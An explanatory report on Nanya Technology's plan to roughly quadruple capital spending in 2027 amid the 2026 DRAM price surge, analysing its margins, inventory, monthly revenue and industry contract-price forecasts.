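# Nanya's plan to quadruple capital spending in 2027 as DRAM prices surge

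## Nanya, DRAM and the announcement of July 2026

Nanya Technology is a Taiwanese company that designs and makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. On 10 July 2026 its president, Pei-Ing Lee, told an online briefing that the company planned capital spending of more than NT$200 billion (about US$6.2 billion) in 2027, roughly four times its budget for 2026. Nanya reported its second-quarter results the same day. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was 79.5%, up from minus 20.6% a year earlier.

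Nanya's 2027 spending figure is less exact than the headlines suggested. 吳 (2026), in *看好記憶體續缺貨！南亞科明年砸逾2000億 拚擴產迎AI商機*, reported that Lee called it a preliminary internal plan and that the board had not yet approved the budget. The Chinese phrase in that report means roughly "as high as NT$200-odd billion", which suggests both an upper limit and an amount above NT$200 billion. English reports kept only one of these meanings. Tom's Hardware's *Nanya to quadruple capital spending to $6.2 billion in 2027* gives "more than" NT$200 billion, while Han (2026), in *Nanya lifts long-term capacity to 50%, eyes 4x capex in 2027*, wrote "as much as". The difference matters little, since four times the 2026 budget of NT$52 billion is NT$208 billion.

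In August Nanya raised its 2026 budget to NT$69.7 billion, as the market research firm TrendForce noted, so the NT$200 billion planned for 2027 is now a little under three times the 2026 budget, rather than four times. The 2027 plan is still more than four times Nanya's combined capital spending for the three years before 2026, which was NT$13.2 billion in 2023, NT$16.1 billion in 2024 and NT$13.4 billion in 2025.

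### How DRAM is made and priced

DRAM (dynamic random access memory) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor controlling access to it. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, but a processor can access it far faster than it can access a disk or flash drive, so nearly every device with a processor needs some.

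Manufacturers make DRAM on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. They build hundreds of identical chips on each wafer, layer by layer, over months. They then test the wafer, cut it up and package the chips that work. Output in bits is the number of wafers started multiplied by the working chips per wafer and the bits per chip.

A company needs more machines, and eventually a new factory to house them, to start many more wafers. It can also get more bits from each wafer by moving to a newer manufacturing process with smaller memory cells. The recent processes are called "10nm-class" and have labels such as 1b, 1c and 1d, each fitting more bits on a wafer than the one before. Most of the industry's growth in 2026 was expected to come from new processes. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports that suppliers are relying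 on them because new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, take so long to build. Nanya's 2027 capital spending will go mainly into such a building, a factory called Fab 5A, which will run the company's 1b process.

DRAM comes in several standards, and a buyer usually cannot swap one for another. DDR4 reached the market in 2014 and DDR5 about seven years later. DDR5 is faster and runs at a lower voltage, but it does not work in computers designed for DDR4, so demand for DDR4 lasts as long as people make and repair equipment that uses it. LPDDR4 and LPDDR5 are low-power versions, mostly for phones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of vertically connected DRAM chips placed right beside an AI processor. A thousand or more data lines connect the stack to the processor, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM. HBM takes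 more wafer area per bit than conventional DRAM, so a manufacturer that switches wafers to HBM produces fewer bits in total.

Large buyers such as cloud companies and PC makers negotiate a contract price with the manufacturer for a month or a quarter. Smaller buyers and traders pay the spot price, which is the open-market price for immediate sale and can change daily. Contract prices matter more for a manufacturer's revenue, and they depend on how much different buyers are willing to pay. According to TrendForce, cloud companies were the most willing to accept increases in the second quarter of 2026, and other customers then followed to avoid losing their share of the supply. Many buyers have since signed long-term agreements, which fix volumes and sometimes prices for several years. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that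 price ceilings in such agreements cover nearly half the volume buyers procure.

Because chips differ in size, the industry compares prices per bit. A company's average selling price (ASP) is its revenue divided by the number of bits it shipped. The research firm Counterpoint put the market-wide average at US$1.9 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). At that price, the 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) of memory in an ordinary laptop would cost about US$243. This is only a rough guide to what a laptop maker pays, because the average covers all kinds of DRAM, including expensive HBM. Nanya's ASP rose by more than 60% between the first and second quarters, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Rally Lifts Nanya Tech’s 2Q Gross Margin to Nearly 80%* (2026).

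### Gross margin and capital spending

Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, as a share of revenue. If a firm sells a batch of memory for NT$100 and the batch cost NT$70 to make, its gross margin is 30%. If the price doubles and the cost stays the same, the firm keeps NT$130 out of NT$200, and the margin rises to 65%. If the price instead drops to NT$60, the margin falls to about minus 17%. Nanya's gross margin was negative in the second quarter of 2025, when it made a gross loss of NT$2.17 billion on revenue of NT$10.53 billion, CFOtech Asia reported. Gross margin doesn't account for research, sales staff or tax. Nanya's margin after research and selling costs was 73.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

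Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, and it reduces reported profit only later. Say the same firm buys a machine for NT$50 million and expects to use it for five years. It pays the full amount at once, but its accounts charge only NT$10 million a year, as depreciation, starting when the machine goes into use. A chipmaker can therefore report a record margin in the same year it commits to a record investment. The depreciation lowers margins in later years, whatever the price of memory is then. Lee put the eventual cost of the new plant at full capacity at about NT$480 billion, so the later charges will be large.

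### Nanya's owners, factories and rank

Nanya was founded in 1995, according to Alpha Spread's investor profile *Nanya Technology Corp*. It belongs to the Formosa Plastics group, a large Taiwanese industrial conglomerate, and is named after Nan Ya Plastics, the group company that founded it. Four customers, SanDisk, Kioxia, Solidigm and Cisco, became shareholders in April 2026, paying a total of NT$78.72 billion for 10.19% of the company. The first three make solid-state drives, which use a little DRAM as a fast buffer. Solidigm's parent is SK hynix, the world's second-largest DRAM maker. That even Solidigm went outside its group to secure ordinary memory suggests Nanya has not exaggerated the shortage to please investors.

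Nanya currently produces DRAM at Fab 3A, in the Taishan district of New Taipei City, and is building Fab 5A in the same district. According to The Next Web's *Nanya plans a $6bn spending surge in 2027* (2026), the new factory will roughly double Nanya's capacity. Its first phase is to reach 30,000 wafers per month in 2028. By comparison, Samsung expected its P3 factory alone to reach about 115,000 per month by the end of 2026.

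Nanya was the fifth-largest DRAM supplier in the first quarter of 2026, although many reports call it the fourth-largest. An older Focus Taiwan story already gives it that rank, as does TrendForce's ranking for the quarter, which Evertiq (2026) published in June and which lists Nanya with revenue of US$1.55 billion and 1.6% of the market. That table has no line for CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, but lists US$7.78 billion for "Others". The later table in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) splits the same amount into US$7.34 billion for CXMT, nearly five times Nanya's revenue, and US$0.44 billion for everyone else.

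Whatever its exact rank, Nanya is far smaller than the market leaders. Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron together held about 90% of the market in the first quarter. Nanya's share has since risen to 1.7% in the second quarter and about 2.2% in the third, when its revenue was nearly US$4.18 billion, compared with Samsung's US$72.8 billion. A supplier this small more or less has to accept the market price. Nanya could double its output without moving the world price of memory very far, and it could do little to hold the price up if the big three and CXMT expanded together.

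### What Nanya sells

Nanya sells DDR3 through DDR5 and the low-power equivalents, but most of its business is in the older products. Lee said in January 2026 that DDR4 and LPDDR4 made up roughly 70% of shipments. DDR5 brought in 10% of revenue, according to Nanya Technology's *Q1 2026 Investor Conference* (2026). Nanya makes no standard HBM, and Lee has ruled out competing in HBM2 through HBM4.

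Nanya profits from AI partly because the big three have been moving their factories to newer products, leaving gaps in DDR4 and DDR3 that Nanya fills. AI data centres also use a good deal of ordinary memory. In its investor presentation, Nanya Technology named solid-state drives, network cards and the small controllers that supervise servers as sources of strong demand for DDR4, LPDDR4 and DDR5. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times*, reported that products for AI infrastructure and servers accounted for more than 20% of Nanya's revenue in the first half of 2026.

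Taiwanese brokerages cited by The Next Web expect server-related products to grow to more than 60% of sales by 2027. The Next Web presents the spending plan as an escape from commodity memory, but that is hard to reconcile with what Nanya has said about the factory. In March the company listed Fab 5A's products as DDR5, DDR4 and low-power DDR4, all conventional DRAM. In October Lee said that Nanya would keep its present product mix in the short term, according to SETN's *南亞科擴大資本支出 未來月產能5萬片*. More of this memory may well go into servers, but it will still be conventional DRAM, and its price will rise and fall with the rest of that market.

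Nanya has one project closer to the AI processor, a customised form of HBM for edge AI, which runs on devices such as PCs and cameras rather than in data centres. It has been developing this memory with the chip designers Etron Technology and Piecemakers Technology and the packaging company Formosa Advanced Technologies. In July, the project's target date was the end of 2026.

By December the project had reached the stage of small deliveries. Nanya's presentation for the first quarter already credited "initial revenue" to a customised AI memory that it calls UWIO. At the October results briefing, Lee said the company had begun shipping small quantities of customised DRAM with a high number of data connections, according to SETN's *南亞科客製DRAM出貨 未來規劃曝*. Neither statement expressly ties these shipments to the work with Etron and Piecemakers, though the descriptions fit. Nanya still relies on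 others for wafer-to-wafer bonding, an important manufacturing step that joins two whole wafers face to face before they are cut into chips. It plans to bring this step in-house only at the end of 2028, at a packaging plant in Pingtung in southern Taiwan. Nanya has published no sales figure for the product, but "small quantities" suggests that it had almost no effect on the 79.5% margin. Nanya's results therefore reflect the price of conventional DRAM with almost no HBM mixed in, which makes them unusually easy to interpret.

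For the same reason, the investment depends on that price. In March, Lee expected the tightest supply to last through the first half of 2027 and the shortage to continue into 2028. In July, he spoke of several more quarters of shortage. Focus Taiwan's *Nanya Technology expects DRAM prices, margins to rise in Q4* (2026) reported that in October he still called the market severely undersupplied and expected prices and margins to keep rising through the end of the year. But Fab 5A is to start its first wafers only in the second half of 2027. Even on Lee's forecast, the new factory could reach volume in the last stretch of the shortage or just after it, and it will then have to make money for many years at prices nobody knows yet. The question is whether a price surge in 2026 justifies a factory that reaches volume only in 2028.

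## What the company accounts show

Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Nanya's revenue rose nearly eightfold, while the cost of the memory it sold rose by only a third. Amounts in the table are in billions of New Taiwan dollars, and the last two columns show the change from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Cost of goods | Gross profit | Gross margin | Net income | Price per bit | Bit shipments |
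|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 10.53 | 12.69 | −2.17 | −20.6% | −4.11 | down mid-single digits | up nearly 70% |
| Q3 2025 | 18.78 | 15.30 | 3.47 | 18.5% | 1.56 | up about 40% | up more than 20% |
| Q4 2025 | 30.09 | 15.33 | 14.76 | 49.0% | 11.09 | up (no figure) | no figure |
| Q1 2026 | 49.09 | 15.77 | 33.32 | 67.9% | 26.06 | up more than 70% | down mid-single digits |
| Q2 2026 | 82.55 | 16.93 | 65.62 | 79.5% | 50.19 | up more than 60% | flat |
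| Q3 2026 | 133.65 | 19.17 | 114.48 | 85.7% | 87.63 | up more than 60% | down mid-single digits |

The first row comes from Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2026), a digest of the company's slides and briefing. For the third quarter of 2025, Taipei Times (2025) gave the margin and revenue growth, and the other amounts follow from these. The next two rows come from Nanya Technology's investor presentation for the first quarter of 2026. *Nanya sales surge as DRAM prices drive margin gains* (Mitchell, 2026) gave the figures for the second quarter of 2026, and 三立新聞網's *快訊／南亞科法說 Ｑ3營收驚人數字曝* (2026) gave those for the third.

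Nanya's net income for the third quarter of 2026 was NT$87.63 billion. This is the difference between the NT$163.88 billion it earned in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *南亚科技 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 1638.79 亿新台币* (2026), and the NT$76.25 billion it earned in the first half. Dividing the third-quarter figure by 3.45 billion shares gives the NT$25.40 per share that Nanya reported. The figure is also consistent with the 5,505% year-on-year rise in 三立新聞網's *AI引爆DRAM漲價潮！「這大廠」Q3獲利年增5505% 目標價直奔527元* (2026).

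The 684% year-on-year growth is measured from a low point, so it looks bigger than it would from almost any other quarter. Nanya believed the market for non-AI DRAM hit bottom at the end of the second quarter of 2025, when its average price was down by a mid-teens percentage from a year earlier. The company was then in its eleventh straight quarter of losses, a run that ended in the third quarter, Han reported in *Nanya sees DDR4 price and volume growth; annual contract talks emerge*.

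The profits are still very large by Nanya's standards. Its presentation lists annual net income since 2013, and the total through 2025 is about NT$206 billion. Nanya earned four-fifths of that amount in the first nine months of 2026. Its net income in the third quarter alone was higher than in 2017 and 2018 combined, the two best years from 2013 to 2025.

### Gross margin depends on price and unit cost

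Suppose a company sells *q* bits at an average price *p*, and each bit costs *c* to make. Its revenue is *pq* and its cost of goods is *cq*, so:

gross margin = (*pq* − *cq*) / *pq* = 1 − *c*/*p*

Gross margin depends on the price and cost of each bit, so selling more bits raises it only if that lowers the cost of each one, for instance by spreading the factory's fixed costs over more output. In the second quarter of 2025, Nanya shipped nearly 70% more bits than in the quarter before, but its gross loss doubled, from NT$1.07 billion to NT$2.17 billion, because it was selling each bit for less than it cost to make.

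In that quarter *c*/*p* was 12.69 divided by 10.53, or 1.21. A year later it was 16.93 divided by 82.55, or 0.21. Working out how much of the fall came from price and how much from cost requires knowing how many more bits Nanya shipped. Its reports don't give an exact figure, but they contain enough information to estimate a range.

Nanya's shipments grew by an estimated 18% to 40% between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The lower limit is based on reported shipments. First-quarter shipments more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. Second-quarter shipments were nearly 70% above the first quarter's in 2025 but level with them in 2026, so growth between the second quarters was at least about 18% (2 divided by 1.7). The upper limit is based on revenue and price. First-quarter revenue in 2026 was 6.8 times that of a year earlier, and Nanya said its price had more than tripled.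 After a small allowance for the exchange rate, first-quarter shipments were at most about 2.4 times those of a year earlier, which limits growth between the second quarters to about 40% (2.4 divided by 1.7).

At 30%, near the middle of the range, memory that Nanya sold for NT$100 in the second quarter of 2025 had cost it about NT$121. A year later, the same amount of memory sold for about NT$603, while its cost had risen only to about NT$124. The margin rose from minus 21% to 79%.

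Nanya's price rose to between 5.6 and 6.6 times its old level, while its cost per bit changed by somewhere between a 5% fall and a 13% rise. If the cost per bit had stayed the same, the price rise alone would have raised the gross margin from minus 20.6% to between 78% and 82%, a range that includes the actual margin of 79.5%.

The formula also explains why the margin has been rising more slowly. It gained 18.9 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, 11.6 in the second and 6.2 in the third, although the price rises were of similar size. Each price rise of 60% or 70% cuts *c*/*p* by about two-fifths, so the margin gains less as *c*/*p* gets smaller. The smaller gain in the third quarter therefore doesn't mean that prices were levelling off.

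Costs began to reduce Nanya's margin slightly in the third quarter. Its cost of goods rose 13% while shipments fell by about 5%, so the cost per bit rose by nearly a fifth. Without that increase, the margin would have been about 88%.

Part of the increase may be bonuses. Nanya Technology's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) for the first quarter state that the company sets aside between 1% and 12% of pre-tax profit for employees and books the charge under operating costs or operating expenses. It set aside NT$1.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and nothing a year earlier, when it made a loss. This charge grows with memory prices, even if production takes no more materials or labour.

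Nanya's costs are also low because its machines are old. At the end of March 2026, its machinery and equipment, which had cost NT$245.2 billion, had a book value of NT$46.0 billion after depreciation. Company-wide depreciation was NT$2.86 billion in the first quarter, down from NT$3.89 billion a year earlier, even though shipments had more than doubled. Nanya had not yet started depreciating another NT$31.6 billion of plant that was still under construction.

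Nanya therefore earned the 79.5% margin at a factory it has largely paid for. Fab 5A's margin would probably be lower at first, even at the same memory prices.

### Price and volume, quarter by quarter

In the first quarter of 2026, prices rose by more than 70% and shipments fell, according to the press release from Nanya Technology (2026). The company released its second-quarter results on 10 July, together with the spending plan. In the second quarter, prices rose by more than 60% and shipments were flat, as TechNews 科技新報's *南亞科 Q2 毛利率衝上 79.5%「超過台積電」！總座李培瑛正向看韓廠大擴產* (2026) reported the same day. In the third quarter, prices again rose by more than 60% and shipments fell slightly, as they had in the first.

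Multiplying the percentage change in shipments by the previous quarter's revenue gives volume's contribution to the change in revenue. The rest is the contribution of price, including a small exchange-rate effect. If "mid-single digits" means 5%, lower volume reduced revenue by about NT$1.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while higher prices added about NT$20.5 billion. In the second quarter, volume had no effect and prices accounted for the whole increase of NT$33.5 billion. In the third, lower volume reduced revenue by about NT$4.1 billion and higher prices added about NT$55 billion.

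Nanya's quarterly revenue grew by more than NT$100 billion between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, even though the company sold fewer bits at the end of that period than at the start.

Volume had mattered more in 2025, accounting for between a quarter and a third of the revenue increase in the third quarter. It is harder to separate the effects of price and volume in the fourth quarter, when revenue rose 60%. Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q3 2025 earnings summary* records a forecast that shipments would be flat or slightly up from their September level, with most of the growth coming from price. But actual shipments may have exceeded the forecast, and September's may have been above the third-quarter average, so the price rise could have been well below 60%.

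Lee attributed the price rise in the third quarter of 2026 to old long-term contracts running out and new, higher prices replacing them, according to 三立新聞網's *南亞科宣布Q3獎金 屏東新產能規劃曝* (2026). Nanya had been selling some of its memory at prices agreed when the market was cheaper, so part of the third-quarter rise reflects market increases from earlier months. Its average price is therefore a poor guide to when the market moved.

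### Why shipments did not grow

Nanya's prices rose sixfold in a year, but it couldn't sell more DRAM because it had already sold most of its spare stock and had no new factory.

Nanya Technology's stock of finished memory fell from NT$21.5 billion at the end of March 2025 to NT$9.8 billion a year later, according to its first-quarter accounts. Total inventories fell from NT$37.6 billion to NT$27.3 billion by the end of December, and to NT$24.3 billion by the end of March 2026. The value of half-made chips changed much less, from NT$15.7 billion to NT$14.0 billion. Companies normally value inventory at what it cost to make, so the rise in selling prices doesn't distort this comparison.

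The drop is even steeper relative to sales. At each quarter's sales pace, the finished stock fell from about eight months of sales in March 2025 to about eight weeks a year later.

Nanya probably increased shipments so fast in the middle of 2025 by selling from its eight months' stock of finished chips, since a memory factory cannot raise its output by 70% in three months. Over the year to March 2026, inventories fell by NT$13.3 billion and the cost of goods sold was about NT$59 billion, so roughly a fifth of what Nanya sold, measured at cost, came from running down stock. The extra stock was nearly exhausted by the spring of 2026, and from then on shipments had to stay close to what the factory could make.

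Nanya was not expanding its factory. In the autumn of 2025 it told investors that its next major expansion would not come until 2027. Any gains from newer processes were too small to raise quarterly shipments in 2026.

Nanya nevertheless forecast that shipments would grow over 2026 as a whole. In the spring it targeted a percentage increase in the teens, and in July it expected one in the high teens, according to Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Shipments could stay level throughout 2026 and still show a healthy annual increase, because the 2025 total includes a first quarter in which Nanya shipped less than half as much as it did a year later. The high-teens figure looks harder to reach after the fall in the third quarter.

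Nanya's stock of finished chips shrank by more than half while prices climbed, which is evidence that the company was not holding memory back to push prices up, at least up to March 2026. Hoarding would have made the stock grow. In July the company was still reporting low inventory. Shipments fell again in the third quarter, but there is no comparable breakdown of the stock for that period, so the evidence against hoarding is weaker.

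Nanya's customers owed it NT$25.2 billion at the end of March 2026, about 46 days of sales, down from about 60 days a year earlier. Almost none of it was overdue. Operations brought in NT$31.5 billion of cash during the quarter, more than the NT$26.1 billion of net income. Nanya therefore doesn't appear to have inflated its sales by pressing memory on customers who couldn't yet pay, a practice that tends to make unpaid bills grow faster than revenue.

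Nanya's accounts don't show whether customers used the memory they bought. If some bought more than they needed because they feared a worse shortage, they would have extra chips in their warehouses and would buy less once they felt confident of supply.

### Reviewed accounts and average prices

Nanya labels the numbers in its first-quarter press release unaudited. The accounting firm KPMG later reviewed the accounts for that quarter and found nothing to suggest that they were materially wrong. In a review, accountants question management and run analytical checks. This is much less work than an audit, so KPMG expressed no audit opinion. The gross profit in the reviewed accounts matches the press release to the nearest NT$1 million. The cost of goods differs from the presentation by about NT$9 million because the accounts put a small adjustment for unrealised profit on a separate line.

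The lack of detail in these figures is a bigger concern than misstatement. The reviewed accounts divide first-quarter revenue into two product lines, DRAM at NT$49.07 billion and "others" at NT$0.02 billion. They don't give separate revenue, prices or shipments for DDR3, DDR4, DDR5 or the low-power versions.

An average price can also rise when no individual price does. If a company sells equal numbers of bits of two products, one at NT$1 and the other at NT$2, its average price is NT$1.50. If the more expensive product then grows to three-quarters of the bits sold, the average rises 17% to NT$1.75, with both prices unchanged.

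A change of mix like this could account for some of Nanya's increase in any one quarter, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. It can't account for most of a sixfold rise in a year. Even if Nanya had switched its entire output from one product to another, the second would have had to sell for six times as much per bit as the first. A large shift is also unlikely because Lee said in October that the company was keeping its present mix.

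The missing detail matters more for Fab 5A. Nanya's profit depends heavily on the shortage of older DDR4 if DDR4 prices rose much faster than DDR5 prices, and less on any one product if the two rose together. An average rise of more than 60% is consistent with either case.

The breakdown by region is also a poor guide to where the chips are used, or in what products. Hong Kong was the largest destination in the first quarter, with NT$19.3 billion, or 39% of revenue, followed by Taiwan with NT$11.5 billion and mainland China with NT$6.0 billion. But Hong Kong is a trading and logistics centre, so a chip sent there may end up in a server, a television or a distributor's stock anywhere in the world.

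### Monthly revenue since July

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month, so there are more recent figures than the third-quarter results. July's revenue was 49.3% higher than June's. October's was NT$46.48 billion, up 3.07% from September (Han, 2026, *Nanya Technology's October revenue hits record high for 12th consecutive month*). November's was NT$47.33 billion, up 1.83% from October (东方财富网, 2026, *南亚科11月营收同比增长365% 连续13个月创高*). Each of these months set a record, and November's was the thirteenth in a row.

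Nanya's October revenue and its three quarterly totals for 2026 add up to NT$311.76 billion, which matches the ten-month total it published. The monthly and quarterly figures can also be used to date the slowdown. October's growth rate implies September revenue of about NT$45.1 billion, which leaves NT$88.6 billion for July and August together. Each month set a record, so July revenue must have been between NT$43.5 billion and NT$44.3 billion. Revenue therefore grew by less than 4% from July to September.

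Nanya's revenue jumped at the start of July, then stayed nearly level for the rest of the third quarter. If it had remained at June's level of more than NT$29 billion a month, third-quarter revenue would have been about 7% higher than in the second quarter. The reported increase was 61.9%. The timing of the jump fits Lee's explanation.

Growth in the fourth quarter will almost certainly be far slower. If December's revenue equals November's, Nanya's revenue for the quarter will be about NT$141 billion, an increase of less than 6%. It would still be the company's best quarter.

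Nanya's monthly revenue figures don't show how much of the slowdown comes from slower price growth, because the company doesn't publish price and volume separately each month. According to the headline of Han's report on October, prices rose and shipments declined, so prices must have risen by more than the 3.07% increase in revenue. A drop in shipments can hide quite a large price rise. When Nanya has little stock, the timing of a few large shipments can also move monthly revenue by several per cent.

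Year-on-year growth rates are a worse guide. Nanya's rate fell from 488% in October to 365% in November even though revenue rose, because revenue in November 2025 was already about 29% higher than in October 2025. The same thing will happen in December, when the year-earlier figure rises again to about NT$12 billion.

Comparing July with October is more useful because both months start a quarter, and many DRAM contracts are quarterly. Nanya's revenue rose by half in July and by 3% in October. The contrast probably overstates the change in the market, because July included the catch-up from the expired contracts and October apparently had nothing similar. Even so, a 60% rise in Nanya's average price for the fourth quarter would now require an implausible fall in shipments or extraordinary December revenue. January 2027 revenue will be the first to include the next round of quarterly contracts.

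## What price surveys show about the shortage

Nanya makes no standard HBM, the memory used with AI processors, but the AI boom still raised the price of nearly everything the company sells because HBM and conventional DRAM are made on the same production lines. S&P Global (2026) explained in January that the more capacity the big manufacturers give to HBM, the less ordinary memory they make for servers, PCs and consumer electronics.

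### How AI demand reached DDR4

In March 2024, Micron told investors that HBM3E, then the newest generation of HBM, takes about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 made on the same process for the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for the next generation, HBM4. An HBM chip needs extra room for the vertical connections that run through it and for its much wider data interface. Stacking also wastes more chips, since one faulty layer can spoil a whole stack.

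Suppose a manufacturer starts 100,000 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and gets 100 units of memory from them. If it moves 20,000 of those wafers to HBM, they produce only about 7 units instead of 20. Total output falls to about 87 units, and DDR5 output falls by a fifth, to 80. To make as much DDR5 as before, the manufacturer would need a process that fits 25% more bits on each wafer.

AI also uses a great deal of DDR5. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, do much of their work on general-purpose servers with ordinary processors. According to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), these servers remain the main memory platform for agents. The servers use memory modules called RDIMMs.

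When Nvidia opened talks in May 2025 on its HBM purchases for 2026, buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers, and early prices were well below those for 2025. Cloud companies then began stockpiling server DDR5. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* reports TrendForce's finding that the profit on a wafer of server DDR5 was catching up with the profit on HBM3E in the fourth quarter of 2025. A drop in HBM demand would therefore not necessarily bring wafers back to DDR4, because manufacturers would use them for server DDR5 first.

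In mid-2025, the three largest DRAM makers began announcing end-of-life plans for PC and server DDR4 and for LPDDR4X phone memory. Customers had to place their last orders, so they rushed to stock up just as supply was shrinking. TrendForce's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) forecast that contract prices for consumer DDR4 would rise more than 40% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 10–15% for conventional DRAM overall.

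Despite its name, TrendForce's "consumer DRAM" category includes memory for cars, networking equipment and server solid-state drives, as well as for televisions and set-top boxes. This makes it the closest of TrendForce's categories to Nanya's business. Router makers and similar buyers couldn't switch quickly to DDR5, because a new design takes time to develop and test, so they had to compete for the remaining DDR4.

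Some of the competition came from AI data centres. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) of 8 July named server solid-state drives and networking equipment as the main source of growing demand for consumer DRAM in the second half of the year, mostly for 8- and 16-gigabit chips. *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices* (Han, 2026), published the same week, linked higher DDR4 prices to the shortage of these drives.

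The shortage then spread to even older memory as some buyers turned to DDR3 and DDR2, which were easier to get. TrendForce's *Consumer DRAM Shortages Extend to DDR2 Products* estimated that DDR2 contract prices would rise 55–60% in the second quarter of 2026 and another 35–40% in the third. DDR2 is more than twenty years old and AI servers have no use for it, so this is good evidence that the price rises spread through factory capacity and displaced buyers, not only through AI companies' own purchases.

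Taiwanese manufacturers shifted capacity to DDR4, but TrendForce judged in July that they couldn't replace the supply that the three largest DRAM makers had withdrawn, because their new factories were still under construction.

A fairly small shortage can raise memory prices sharply. *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, projected that DRAM prices would rise 125% in 2026 because of a 6.3% undersupply. It also projected a 7% fall in phone and PC makers' demand for memory. Computers don't work without DRAM, so most buyers pay more before they buy less, and prices have to rise a long way before enough buyers drop out.

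### Contract prices from 2025 to early 2027

TrendForce publishes a forecast for each quarter and sometimes revises it as negotiations proceed. The table shows its figures for the change in conventional DRAM contract prices from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | First figure | Latest figure | Basis of the latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +10–15% | +10–15% | Forecast, July 2025 |
| Q4 2025 | +8–13% | +45–50% | Outcome, February 2026 |
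| Q1 2026 | +55–60% | +90–95% | Forecast, February 2026 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | +58–63% | Forecast, March 2026 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18% | Forecast, July 2026 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +10–15% | Forecast, November 2026 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | +5–10% | Forecast, November 2026 |

TrendForce's forecasts were much too low when the surge began. In late October 2025, with the quarter's contracts still under negotiation, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (TrendForce, 2025) raised the forecast fourth-quarter price increase from 8–13% to 18–23% and warned that the forecast would probably go higher. The actual increase, reported by Evertiq (2026) in February, was at least twice the revised forecast. TrendForce began 2026 by forecasting a first-quarter increase of 55–60%. On 2 February, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (TrendForce, 2026) raised that to 90–95% and forecast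 that PC memory prices would at least double.

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a price rise of 58–63% for the second quarter and described "catch-up pricing", in which suppliers raised the prices of cheaper categories towards those of more expensive ones. Price growth then slowed sharply. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), which reports the latest figures from a TrendForce event in Seoul on 18 November, puts the rise at 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027.

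If each quarter's rise fell in the middle of TrendForce's latest range, contract prices were about 5.1 times their second-quarter 2025 level in the second quarter of 2026, 5.9 times in the third and 6.7 times in the fourth. These estimates rest mostly on forecasts, but revenue figures support them. Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That means the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier, compared with 5.3 times based on TrendForce's ranges. Counterpoint's figure should be lower because it includes HBM, whose price has risen less.

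DDR4 became very expensive for such an old product. The average price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip had reached US$25 by about the start of September, 8.6 times its price a decade earlier, according to Sozinov's *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*. That is about US$3.13 per gigabit, compared with Counterpoint's market-wide average of US$1.9 for the third quarter. It is also within the range of US$3 to US$5.50 per gigabit that TrendForce expects for HBM4 in 2027. A manufacturer with an old, paid-for factory could charge almost as much per bit as the makers of the most advanced memory, without the extra wafer area or stacking that HBM4 requires.

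Long-term agreements slowed the rise in DDR5 prices. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast a 13–18% rise in server DRAM prices in the third quarter, partly because several American cloud companies had signed agreements that restrict price increases. TrendForce expected suppliers to raise prices for customers without such agreements and for extra memory sold outside them. Some suppliers had also built expected increases into their second-quarter prices.

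### Spot prices turned first

The spot market had cooled before contract prices slowed this much. In June, buyers were resisting higher quotes and mainstream DDR4 rose only 0.28%, according to Read's *Memory Spot Price Update*. It rose 0.67% in the week to 19 August, according to TrendForce News' *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026), a pace that would add about 9% in a quarter. DDR5 was stronger for a time. Han's *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (2026) reported in July that AI and server buyers were absorbing the available supply.

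Prices began to fall in early November, when DDR5 spot prices dropped about 1% amid fears that investment in AI data centres would weaken after the US midterm elections, according to *DDR5 현물가격 '1% 하락', 또 'AI 고점론'…삼성·SK하이닉스 수요 위축되나* (이, 2026). *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) reported that by 18 November the weakness was concentrated in DDR4, with sellers cutting prices to clear stock while buyers waited for further cuts.

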